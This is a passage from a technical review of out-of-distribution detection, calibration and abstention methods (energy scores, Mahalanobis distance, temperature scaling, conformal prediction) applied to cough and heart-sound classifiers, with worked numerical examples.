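$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\Big[\max(0,\,E(x_{\text{in}})-t_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\,t_{\text{out}}-E(x_{\text{out}}))^2\Big],$$

averaged over the training examples. The first part of the penalty applies when a familiar input has energy above $t_{\text{in}}$, and the second when an outlier has energy below $t_{\text{out}}$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 in their experiments.

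For a cough detector, the outliers could be traffic, slammed doors and lawn mowers. With energy targets of −4 for coughs and speech and −2 for outliers, a mower recording with logits of (4, 1) would receive a penalty of about 4.2 before weighting, and training would lower its logits. Unlike ordinary training, this gives the overall size of the logits a meaning. If the detector has only one output, however, raising an outlier's energy is the same as lowering its cough probability, so the method is equivalent to labeling the outliers as non-coughs.

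On photographs from ten classes, ten more rounds of training with outlier images cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 33% to about 3%, while errors on familiar images stayed near 5%. With 100 classes, the share fell less, from 74% to 48%. The outliers came from a huge collection of web images, excluding any that also appeared in the training sets.

A comparable set of outliers may be hard to find for stethoscope recordings. Wu and colleagues describe this problem in medical imaging, where good outside data are scarce and outside collections often contain familiar examples that someone has to filter out. They make substitutes by transforming the training images, for instance by rotating them or reducing them to outlines. An audio version might reverse or scramble recordings in time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a rotated picture still belongs to its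 original class. A transformation that is too mild would train the classifier to reject usable recordings.

There is some evidence of such a drawback. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a related method called outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given an outlier. Detection of new classes improved on most of their tests, but accuracy on altered versions of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Liu and colleagues' method uses a different penalty, so the result may not carry over. If it does, accuracy would fall most on known sounds from a new microphone or age group.

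### Mahalanobis distance

Distance scores skip the logits and compare a recording's internal representation with those of reference recordings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training data through the finished network and compute the average representation $\mu_c$ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with representation $f(x)$, the Mahalanobis distance is

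$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

(Lee and colleagues use the negative square of this distance, which gives the same ranking.) The covariance matrix puts the features on a common scale. Suppose coughs have a standard deviation of 1 on one feature and 3 on another, and the two are uncorrelated. A sound 3 units from the average on the first feature is at distance 3, but a sound 3 units away on the second is only at distance 1, because coughs often vary that much on that feature.

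Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if every class formed a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread, the correct probabilities would have the same form as a softmax classifier's. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove that a trained network's features behave that way. The covariance matrix also has no inverse when there are fewer reference recordings than features, so a developer with 200 coughs and 1,000 features has to reduce or adjust the features first.

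The method's best results came largely from two refinements that Lee and colleagues added to the basic distance. In one test on photographs, with a cutoff that kept 95% of familiar images, the top probability caught 32% of unfamiliar ones, the basic distance caught 55%, and the refined distance caught 96%. One refinement slightly alters each input in the direction that reduces its distance, which requires a gradient calculation for every input. The other combines distances from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation examples. A wearable that omits these refinements to save battery shouldn't be expected to match the 96%.

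The meaning of a distance score depends on its reference group. Solkhan and colleagues measure distance only from coughs that their classifier had correctly detected in validation data, so ordinary speech is far from the reference group even if the training data included plenty of speech. Their score therefore checks the label "cough" more than it tests whether the sound is new, which may be what a cough counter needs. A system that must also recognize unfamiliar sounds among its negatives would need reference groups for both classes.

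### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The system classifies the same recording several times, with different parts switched off each time, and checks how much the answers vary. If pass $n$ gives a cough probability of $p_n$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $N$ passes, then

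$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}.$$

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty is the average uncertainty within each pass and should reflect ambiguity in the sound. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is the disagreement between passes and should reflect a lack of relevant training data.

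| Cough probability over the passes | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 in half, 0.05 in the other half | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first two recordings have the same average probability, and only the split distinguishes them. The third could be a clear cough, or it could be a lawn mower that the model misclassifies the same way on every pass. Dropout can't distinguish these two cases because the passes agree in both. Solkhan and colleagues believe this is why total uncertainty in their cough data was lower for wrong predictions than for right ones.

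### What the scores require

Some of these scores need nothing beyond the finished classifier, while others need extra data or more computing time.

| Score | Before use | For each recording |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, margin or entropy | Nothing extra | One pass |
| Energy | At least two outputs | One pass |
| Energy with outlier training | Outlier recordings and further training | One pass |
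| Mahalanobis distance | Labeled reference recordings, and access to the internal representation | One pass and a distance to each class; Lee and colleagues' input change adds a gradient calculation |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout layers | 20 passes in Solkhan and colleagues' experiments, 5 to 10 on their wearables |

A hospital that buys a classifier may see only the final probability. It could compute the scores in the first row from that, but it would need the vendor's help to compute the others. Park and colleagues chose energy and distance scores for their health models partly because neither requires retraining, so a regulator or an app store can add them to an existing model if it has access to the model's internals.

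### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object to the whole family of methods, arguing that a classifier trained only on familiar classes often lacks the information needed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what the user wants to know. A distance score instead measures whether the network's features are unusual, and a score based on logits mostly measures uncertainty about which label to choose.

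One network was trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its training hadn't required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so it represented the two almost identically. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A network trained to tell coughs from speech could similarly represent a dog's bark much like a cough, because both are short bursts of sound and its training may not have required any feature that separates them.

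To estimate how far any distance score could improve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real system wouldn't have the unfamiliar images in advance, but even with this advantage the classifier made mistakes on difficult collections. More than 5% error remained even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which may be slightly too strong, because the test covers only what a linear classifier can extract from the given features, usually those of a late layer. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers sometimes separated unfamiliar images better.

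Even when a model's representation contains the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, choosing the right features is difficult. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the representation. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one image collection made detection worse on others. In stethoscope recordings, features that reveal a new device might not help detect a new disease.

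Scores based on logits can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Photographs that contain several objects are familiar but hard to label, and these scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks, cutoffs that kept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The scores tested included energy, top probability and entropy.

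Even a perfect model of the training data could not reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar recordings. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the familiar data. Compared with the familiar data, however, the unfamiliar data contain 2 about 7 times as often and −2 about 400 times less often. A score that measured only rarity in the training data, which energy is supposed to approximate, would be the same for both values. The ratio of how common a value is in the two populations, which appears in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, distinguishes them correctly, but calculating it requires knowing what the unfamiliar data look like.

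Collecting more data does not necessarily help a model detect unfamiliar sounds. As familiar examples accumulate, model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters, shrinks toward zero, even though there are as many unfamiliar sounds as before. Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the model later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

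These experiments used images, and one of them used text. The logic applies to audio, but the failure rates may differ because they depend on the network and on how unfamiliar the sounds are. The criticism is most worrying for sounds close to the known classes, such as crackles from a disease missing from the training data, and less worrying for clearly different sounds, such as a lawn mower, if the network has learned enough about sound in general. Li and colleagues themselves find that training on many classes usually improves detection.

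They also recommend first deciding whether detection is the right goal. Under covariate shift, for example from a new stethoscope, a classifier that stays accurate despite the change may be better than one that flags every recording.

### Catching errors as well as unfamiliar sounds

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already suggested a different goal. A system that rejects both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones it would get wrong only has to separate these from the familiar inputs it would get right, not from each other. Under this goal, some of the confusion that Li and colleagues describe is harmless, because the system should reject many familiar inputs with high uncertainty anyway.

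The change of goal also changes which score looks best. Xia and Bouganis trained networks on photographs from 200 classes and measured how well each score separated correct answers from each kind of failure:

| Score | AUROC for errors on familiar images | Average AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |

The energy score was slightly better at finding unfamiliar images but much worse at catching errors. Xia and Bouganis explain that a score can look good at detecting unfamiliar inputs if it rates misclassified familiar inputs as more familiar. This separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly but lets the errors through. Two scores based only on the model's internal representation were no better than guessing at catching errors.

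Which score is better overall depends on the mix of failures, because the combined AUROC is an average of the two columns, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. With these figures, energy has the higher combined AUROC only if errors on familiar recordings make up less than about 11% of the inputs that should be rejected. A cough monitor that records everything in a noisy house might meet that condition, but a clinic where trained staff record heart sounds in a quiet room probably would not, since most of its failures are likely to be faint murmurs.

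Xia and Bouganis propose a combined score that relies mainly on the top probability. With the sign reversed so that higher means more doubt, it is

$$\text{doubt} = (1-p_{\max})\Big(1+e^{-(s-\mu+3\sigma)/\sigma}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is a second score that is low for unfamiliar inputs, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation on familiar data. If $s$ is average, the second factor is about 1.05 and the doubt depends almost entirely on the top probability. A recording with a top probability of 0.95 then has a doubt of 0.05, and one with 0.55 has a doubt of 0.47. If $s$ is six standard deviations below average, the factor rises to about 21, and the doubt of the 0.95 recording rises to 1.05. A cutoff of 0.3 would reject both this unfamiliar recording and the ambiguous one with a top probability of 0.55.

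In their tests, the best version used entropy instead of the top probability, with a second score based on how far the features fell outside their usual range. With cutoffs that kept 95% of correct answers, it accepted 30% of unfamiliar images, compared with 38% for entropy alone, and was almost as good at catching errors. Combining the scores also did little harm where the second score was useless. The method is weak on inputs that get a probability extremely close to 1, because the first factor is then so small that only a very unusual value of $s$ can make up for it.

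Li and colleagues are less hopeful about combining scores. Adding a distance score to the top probability helped some of their networks on texture images but had no clear advantage on two other collections. No combination of scores can separate a familiar input from an unfamiliar one if the network represents them identically. These results are compatible with those of Xia and Bouganis, who claim that combining scores improves rejection, not that it reliably shows where an input came from.

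A simpler alternative is to set a threshold for each score and abstain if either score crosses its threshold. In the cough example, with a minimum margin of 1 and a maximum energy of −2.5, the classifier abstains on both the mower and the cough with speech. Using two thresholds also leads to more abstentions on familiar recordings. If each threshold rejects 5% of them, the two together reject between 5% and 10%.

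Separate thresholds for ambiguity and unfamiliarity can also miss recordings that are moderately ambiguous and moderately unfamiliar. For example, a recording might have a top probability of 0.92 and be half as common outside the training population as inside it. With both costs set to 0.1 in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, the ambiguity contributes 0.064 and the unfamiliarity 0.05. Each is below the cutoff of 0.1, but their sum is 0.114, so the rule rejects a recording that two separate thresholds would accept.

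With two thresholds, however, the clinic can see why the classifier abstained, which it can't tell from a single number. This matters little if every rejected recording goes to the same listener, but more if the clinic wants to ask for a new recording when the sound is unfamiliar and order an ultrasound scan when a murmur is in doubt.

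## Calibrating the scores and setting the review threshold

Chow's rule compares a probability with fixed cutoffs, so it sends the wrong recordings to review when the probabilities are wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a heart-sound classifier gives 100 patients a murmur probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should have a murmur.

### Measuring calibration

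To check calibration, developers sort test recordings into bins by stated probability and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the average stated probability. For a well-calibrated classifier the points lie near the diagonal. *VOLTA* (2026) credits *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) with popularizing these reliability diagrams, together with a summary called the expected calibration error (ECE):

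$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|o_b - \bar p_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of recordings in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $o_b$ is the observed frequency and $\bar p_b$ is the average stated probability. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

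Suppose a cough detector gives 60 sounds a probability of 0.9, and 45 of them are coughs. It gives another 40 sounds a probability of 0.2, and 8 of them are coughs. The probability for the second group is correct and the one for the first is too high by 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. The Brier score is 0.19. Replacing 0.9 with the correct 0.75 brings the ECE to zero but lowers the Brier score only to about 0.18, because the 15 sounds in the first group that aren't coughs still get the same probability as the 45 that are.

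A low ECE therefore does not prove that a classifier is useful. Binning can also hide errors, because probabilities that are too high offset those that are too low in the same bin.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Developers choose the $\tau$ that makes the true labels of held-out recordings most likely. A value above 1 moves the probabilities toward an even split. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes temperature scaling as the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. *VOLTA* cites a 2019 evaluation that found temperature scaling left models less well calibrated than earlier reports had claimed.

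Solkhan and colleagues fitted a temperature of 8.57 for their cough detector on Coswara, which means the original detector was extremely overconfident. This temperature lowers a cough probability of 0.99 to 0.63. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 17 percentage points to 3.

With two classes, however, a temperature cannot change which recordings the classifier is least confident about. Let $m = |z_1 - z_2|$ be the margin. The top probability after scaling is

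$$q_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\tau}}.$$

If two recordings have margins $m_A > m_B$, then for any positive temperature $\tau$, $m_A/\tau > m_B/\tau$, so $e^{-m_A/\tau} < e^{-m_B/\tau}$, and recording A has the higher top probability. This holds for every pair, so ranking the recordings by top probability gives the same order at every temperature. If a clinic has time to review the 100 recordings with the lowest top probabilities, it will review the same 100 before and after scaling, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change.

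Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *COVER*, a study of sleep recordings, that any strictly increasing transformation of a confidence score leaves the possible sets of accepted cases unchanged. Solkhan and colleagues seem to disagree. They write that confidence must be calibrated to be usable for ranking, and they report a gain of over 11 points in accuracy at 50% coverage. If both rankings used the top probability, the temperature can't have produced that gain. They also moved the detection cut, which changed the labels, and they may have used a different confidence score in the comparison.

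The proof does not cover every case. With three classes, changing the temperature can reverse the order. Logits of (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1.8, −5) give top probabilities of 0.79 and 0.77 at a temperature of 1, but 0.43 and 0.50 at a temperature of 5. The order can also change in a two-class system that measures confidence as the distance between the probability and a cutoff other than 0.5.

### Moving the cut along with the temperature

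Scaling the probabilities means the detection cut has to change too. The original detector reported a cough at a probability of 0.70, which corresponds to a logit difference of $\ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847$. Dividing by 8.57 gives 0.099, or a probability of 0.52, so a cut of 0.52 after scaling detects the same coughs as the original 0.70. If the cut stayed at 0.70, a recording would need an original probability of at least 0.9993 to be reported as a cough, which explains why Solkhan and colleagues saw recall collapse when they tried it.

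They chose a new cut of 0.54. This is equivalent to a cut of about 0.80 on the scores before temperature scaling, so the detector also became stricter, even though 0.54 is close to 0.52. Precision rose from 50.6% to 59.9% and recall fell from 82.8% to 70.2%. Moving the old cut to 0.80 would have had the same effect without temperature scaling.

Calibration still matters when the cutoffs come from costs. The review band of 0.05 to 0.21 for a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and specificity assumes the scores are true probabilities, so an overconfident classifier will leave many patients who belong in the band outside it. Scaling with a single temperature can't fix every calibration error, because it never moves a two-class probability across 0.5. For example, it can't correct for a change in prevalence that should lower most of the probabilities.

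### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the scores with the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the score increases. Suppose six recordings, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second recording breaks the upward order because it is positive and the next two are negative. The method gives all three their average outcome, so the calibrated probabilities are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1.

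The example also shows two drawbacks of isotonic regression. It can give recordings with different scores the same probability, and it can assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 based on only a handful of cases. It also needs more data than temperature scaling to be reliable, because it can fit a separate step for every few recordings, while temperature scaling fits only one number.

Unlike temperature scaling, isotonic regression can change the order in which recordings are deferred in a two-class model. For example, a classifier that gives two recordings disease probabilities of 0.20 and 0.70 is more confident about the first, because it gives "healthy" a probability of 0.80. If the classifier underestimates disease and isotonic regression raises the values to 0.35 and 0.90, the first recording becomes the less certain one. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the logit, can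 also change the order through the offset.

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* tested isotonic regression on models that used only cough sounds, fitting it to predictions for coughs left out of training so that no recording helped to calibrate its own score. When probabilities were averaged for each patient, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.21 to 0.11 for logistic regression and from 0.15 to 0.11 for a model built from decision trees.

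The remaining ECE of 0.11 may be mostly noise. Each test group had about 110 patients split into ten bins, and with only about 11 patients per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. The Brier scores fell to 0.18 for both models, but giving every patient the overall tuberculosis rate of 27% would score about 0.20. The calibrated probabilities are therefore more accurate than the original ones, but only slightly more informative than the base rate.

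### The 95th-percentile rule for unfamiliar sounds

Energy and distance scores aren't probabilities, so Chow's cutoffs don't apply to them directly. A common rule is to place the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a set of familiar recordings and have the system abstain on anything above it. Liu et al. and Lee et al. used equivalent cutoffs in their tests on photographs.

The rule sets the threshold so that the system mistakenly rejects 5% of familiar recordings. It is popular because developers can apply it without any unfamiliar recordings, but for the same reason it doesn't show how many of them the threshold will catch.

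Reviewing that share can be a lot of work. A cough monitor worn for 24 hours records 17,280 windows of 5 seconds. Even if nothing unusual happens, the rule sends 5% of them to review. That is 864 windows, or 72 minutes of audio, per patient per day, and 24 hours of audio per day for twenty patients.

To keep the load at five minutes per patient per day, the clinic could review only 60 of each patient's daily windows, or 0.35%. The threshold would have to be at about the 99.65th percentile. Only three or four windows in a sample of 1,000 familiar ones lie above that point, too few to estimate the threshold well. The higher threshold would also miss more unfamiliar sounds. Solkhan and colleagues show this tradeoff for their distance score. A cutoff that kept 95% of correctly detected coughs removed 53% of the false detections, and one that kept 98% removed only 39%.

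Scoring fewer windows is probably a better solution. Solkhan and colleagues' wearable runs a simple acoustic screen continuously and starts the full model only when the screen detects a possible cough. If the screen picked out 500 windows a day, a 5% rejection rate would leave 25 for review, or about two minutes of audio.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores controls the review workload on familiar recordings, but not the error rate among the recordings that the system decides. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, instead sets the threshold from a target error rate $r^*$. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labeled recordings not used in training, and a small allowed probability $\delta$ of the guarantee failing.

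The method sorts these recordings by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the $n$ recordings above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them, and then finds the largest true error rate $b$ that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

If $b$ is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold, which accepts more recordings. Otherwise it moves to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps.

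With no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta$. To claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 accepted cases without an error, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n \leq 0.05$. If the true error rate were 1% or more, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628.

These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. Searching over several thresholds raises the chance that one looks good by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide $\delta$ by the number of search steps. With 1,000 labeled recordings, the search takes ten steps, and the number of accepted cases required when none are errors rises from 299 to 528.

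This method gave their error rate of 0.9% on small photographs, with a target of 1% and a failure probability of 0.1%. They chose the threshold on about 5,000 images, where the error rate was 0.79%, which left some margin for chance variation. They then measured the 0.9% on another 5,000. With a target of 5%, the error rate on the second set was 4.86% at a coverage of 96%.

The margin for sampling error has to be much larger in a small clinical study. If 300 accepted patients include three errors, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.6%. The guarantee also assumes that the labeled and future recordings are independent draws from the same population.

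### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Conformal coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true label, and the user chooses the allowed error $\alpha$, the largest share whose set may miss it. The split version keeps some labeled patients apart for calibration. For two classes, as in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, it works as follows:

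1. Take $n$ calibration patients and compute a score for each, $s_i = 1 - p(\text{true label})$. A high score means that the classifier gave the true label a low probability.
2. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
3. For a new patient, put every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$ into the set.
4. If the set has one label, use that label as the decision. If it has two labels or none, defer.

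With 99 calibration patients and an allowed error of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, a label needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. A patient with a tuberculosis probability of 0.85 then gets the set {tuberculosis}, and one with 0.10 gets {no tuberculosis}. A patient with 0.55 gets both labels, so the system defers.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new patient is no different from the calibration patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or inaccurate, though an inaccurate classifier produces more two-label sets.

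*Classification with Reject Option* interprets two-label sets as ambiguity and empty sets as novelty, but whether this interpretation holds depends on the score. With the probability score above, a set is empty only when both labels fall below $1-\hat q$, which requires $\hat q$ below 0.5 and a patient with a probability near 0.5. An empty set therefore indicates ambiguity, and a lawn mower recording with a cough probability of 0.95 would probably get a confident one-label set despite being unfamiliar. Empty sets are better evidence of novelty when the score measures distance. One experiment in *Classification with Reject Option* uses the distance to the nearest example with the same label, so a case far from both classes can end up with neither label.

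### The error rate among decided cases

A conformal coverage of 90% does not mean that 90% of the automatic decisions are right. A two-label set always contains the true label and an empty set never does. If $P(S)$ is the share of patients with one label and $P(E)$ the share with an empty set, the total error is

$$\alpha = P(E)\times 1 + P(\text{error}\mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{two labels})\times 0,$$

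and therefore

$$P(\text{error}\mid S) = \frac{\alpha - P(E)}{P(S)}.$$

If there are no empty sets, all errors fall on patients who got a single label, because deferred patients can't contribute any. The error rate among single-label patients is therefore the allowed error divided by their share of all patients. The cough-only tuberculosis models gave a single label to about 56% of patients at an allowed error of 10%, which implies an error rate of about 18% among those patients.

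A clinic can estimate the error rate among one-label sets before it knows any true labels. Suppose it processes 200 patients at an allowed error of 10% and gets 120 one-label sets and 4 empty ones. The expected number of errors is 20. The empty sets account for 4, which leaves 16 expected errors among the 120 one-label sets, a rate of 13%. Repeating the calculation for several values of $\alpha$ gives an error-reject curve, from which the clinic can choose a setting. Some rejection rates may be unattainable. In one dataset in *Classification with Reject Option*, the predictor rejected at least 60% of cases at every setting.

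The formula is exact only in an idealized setting where the true label arrives after each prediction and joins the calibration data. With one fixed calibration set, the real error can be higher or lower than $\alpha$ depending on which patients happened to be in the set. *Classification with Reject Option* gives a correction for users who want the limit to hold with probability $1-\delta$. They should run the method at

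$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a 10% error limit at 95% confidence, the target error rate is 6.1% with 1,000 calibration patients but only 1.3% with 200. At a 1.3% target, a weak cough classifier would return two labels for nearly every patient.

### Patients as the unit, and what fails under shift

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration patients and the new patient is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one population. Individual coughs are a poor unit for this argument because coughs from one person share a throat, a microphone and a room, so ten coughs from one patient carry much less information than ten from different patients.

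*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* had between 3 and 50 coughs per person, so it averaged each person's probabilities and then calibrated on people. If it had calibrated on individual coughs, a patient with 50 would have had as much influence as sixteen patients with 3. The guarantee would also have covered a random cough, but a clinic needs one that covers a random patient. Similarly, the 299 accepted cases without an error don't support the claim of an error rate under 1% if they are 299 coughs from 30 patients.

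Calibration cases also have to come from patients whose data weren't used to build the scoring method, because future patients' data won't have been used either. Solkhan and colleagues used the same coughs to build the reference for their distance scores and to set a cutoff, which then failed on the other half of the dataset.

A new microphone breaks exchangeability. Suppose it makes the classifier less accurate, so that the true label falls outside the set for 25% of patients instead of 10%. If the system still decides 56% of cases and returns no empty sets, it gets about 45% of those cases wrong. The estimate from unlabeled patients would still be 18%, because it uses the allowed error rate of 10% rather than the actual 25%. The system's output might not change, so detecting the problem would require new true labels.

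Recalibrating on local patients restores the guarantee for that site. This takes at least 9 patients for an allowed error of 10% and 99 for 1%, but thresholds set from so few patients vary a lot. A clinic can also calibrate separately for each stethoscope model or age group, which gives each group its own guarantee if it has enough patients. An overall guarantee can hold even when the classifier misses most of the few patients with a rare disease.

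### Controlling other losses and learning the score

Conformal risk control extends the method from missed labels to other losses. The user defines a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the threshold gets stricter, for example 1 for releasing a sick patient and 0 for anything else. With $\hat R(\lambda)$ as the average loss of the calibration patients at threshold $\lambda$, the method picks the least strict threshold for which

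$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 199 calibration patients and a limit of 1%, the threshold may release at most one sick patient among them. The expected share of future patients who are sick and released is then at most 1%, again assuming exchangeability. This method doesn't directly apply to selective risk, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the correct decisions than of the wrong ones, which raises the error rate among the rest.

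Each of these methods takes the score as given and only chooses a threshold. Song and colleagues instead learn the score, with a 5% limit on selective risk. Their classifier assigns 30-second stretches of brain recordings to five stages of sleep. They first train a logistic regression to predict when the classifier is wrong, using its probabilities, those of a second model, and measures of how much the two disagree. They then adjust the resulting error score $u$ to accept as many stretches as possible. Each stretch gets a soft acceptance value

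$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-u_i)/T_0}},$$

which is near 1 when the score is well below the threshold $t$ and near 0 when it is well above ($T_0$ sets how sharp the change is). The training maximizes the average of $g$ while keeping the error rate, weighted by $g$, at or below 5%. Every person has the same total weight, however long they slept. The final threshold comes from four people whose recordings played no part in learning the score.

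In tests on 20 people, using the top probability gave an average coverage of 31.5% under the 5% error limit. The learned error score raised this to 48.8%, and the adjustment for coverage raised it to 50.4%, with an actual error rate of 4.5%. With the same number of stretches accepted, the classifier made 1,467 errors using the top probability and 867 using the learned error score. Most of the gain in coverage came from the learned error score, which uses information from a second model to predict where the classifier fails. The adjustment for coverage added only 1.6 percentage points, and it was introduced after a planned set of experiments had failed to meet its success criterion.

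The 5% limit is a target on past data, with no formal guarantee. The study tested only which stretches to accept. Deferred stretches would go to a larger model rather than a person, and that second stage is left to future work. The system also deferred nearly all of the lightest sleep stage, accepting only 19 of the 831 stretches that the classifier had labeled correctly. An audio version could combine a cough detector's margin, energy and distance in the same way. It would need labeled errors from many patients, and a score trained on past errors might not flag a sound unlike any of them.

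## Experiments on cough detection with unfamiliar sounds

In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested cough detectors on music and noise, in what they believed was the first study to use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to improve cough detection. Their networks learned only two classes, coughs and speech, from 14,150 five-second clips. The test set had 802 clips of coughs, 802 of speech, and a varying number of music and other noise, types of sound absent from the training data.

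### Learned confidence and prototype distance

Energy and Mahalanobis scores can work with a finished classifier, but both of the methods that Chen and colleagues tried change how the network learns. The first adds an output $c$, between 0 and 1, for the network's confidence in its label. During training, a low $c$ replaces part of the network's answer with the true label:

$$p'_y = c\,p_y + (1-c), \qquad L = -\log p'_y - \lambda \log c.$$

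Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gave the true label. Lowering $c$ reduces the first term of the loss but increases the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a clip with $p_y = 0.60$ has a loss of 0.51 at full confidence ($c = 1$) and 0.29 at $c = 0.5$, so training pushes $c$ down. For a clip with $p_y = 0.99$, the losses are 0.01 and 0.07, so $c$ stays high. After training, the system flags any clip with a low $c$. The network never trained on music or noise, so the method works only if unfamiliar clips affect it in the same way as difficult coughs and speech.

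The second method, a training loss called IsoMax+, gives each class a prototype, which is a reference point in the network's internal representation. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the network together. If $d_i$ is the distance from a clip to the prototype of class $i$, with both scaled to length 1, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}},$$

where the network also learns $\beta$. The score for unfamiliarity is the distance to the nearest prototype. Suppose one clip is 0.2 from the cough prototype and 1.0 from the speech prototype, and another is 0.9 and 1.7 away. Both get the same cough probability, because the difference is 0.8 each time, but the second is much farther from anything the network knows.

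### Accuracy as the share of unfamiliar sounds rises

With audio sampled at 16 kHz and no unfamiliar clips, a network with neither method was right 99.89% of the time. When unfamiliar clips made up 10% of the test set, its accuracy fell to about 90%, and the two OOD models overtook it. When they made up half, its accuracy was below 50%.

Most of this decline comes from the scoring. *Detecting Cough in Audio Recordings with Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Data Detection Techniques*, Attri's 2023 thesis on the same experiments, allows cough, speech and unfamiliar as answers. The ordinary network can't answer "unfamiliar", so every unfamiliar clip counts as an error. When 10% of the clips are unfamiliar, its accuracy has to be about 0.9989 × 0.90, or 90%. But labelling a lawn mower as speech is harmless in a cough counter. Precision is a better guide because it only counts sounds reported as coughs.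 The ordinary network's precision also fell faster than that of the OOD models as the noise increased, so OOD detection does help, though probably less than the accuracy figures suggest.

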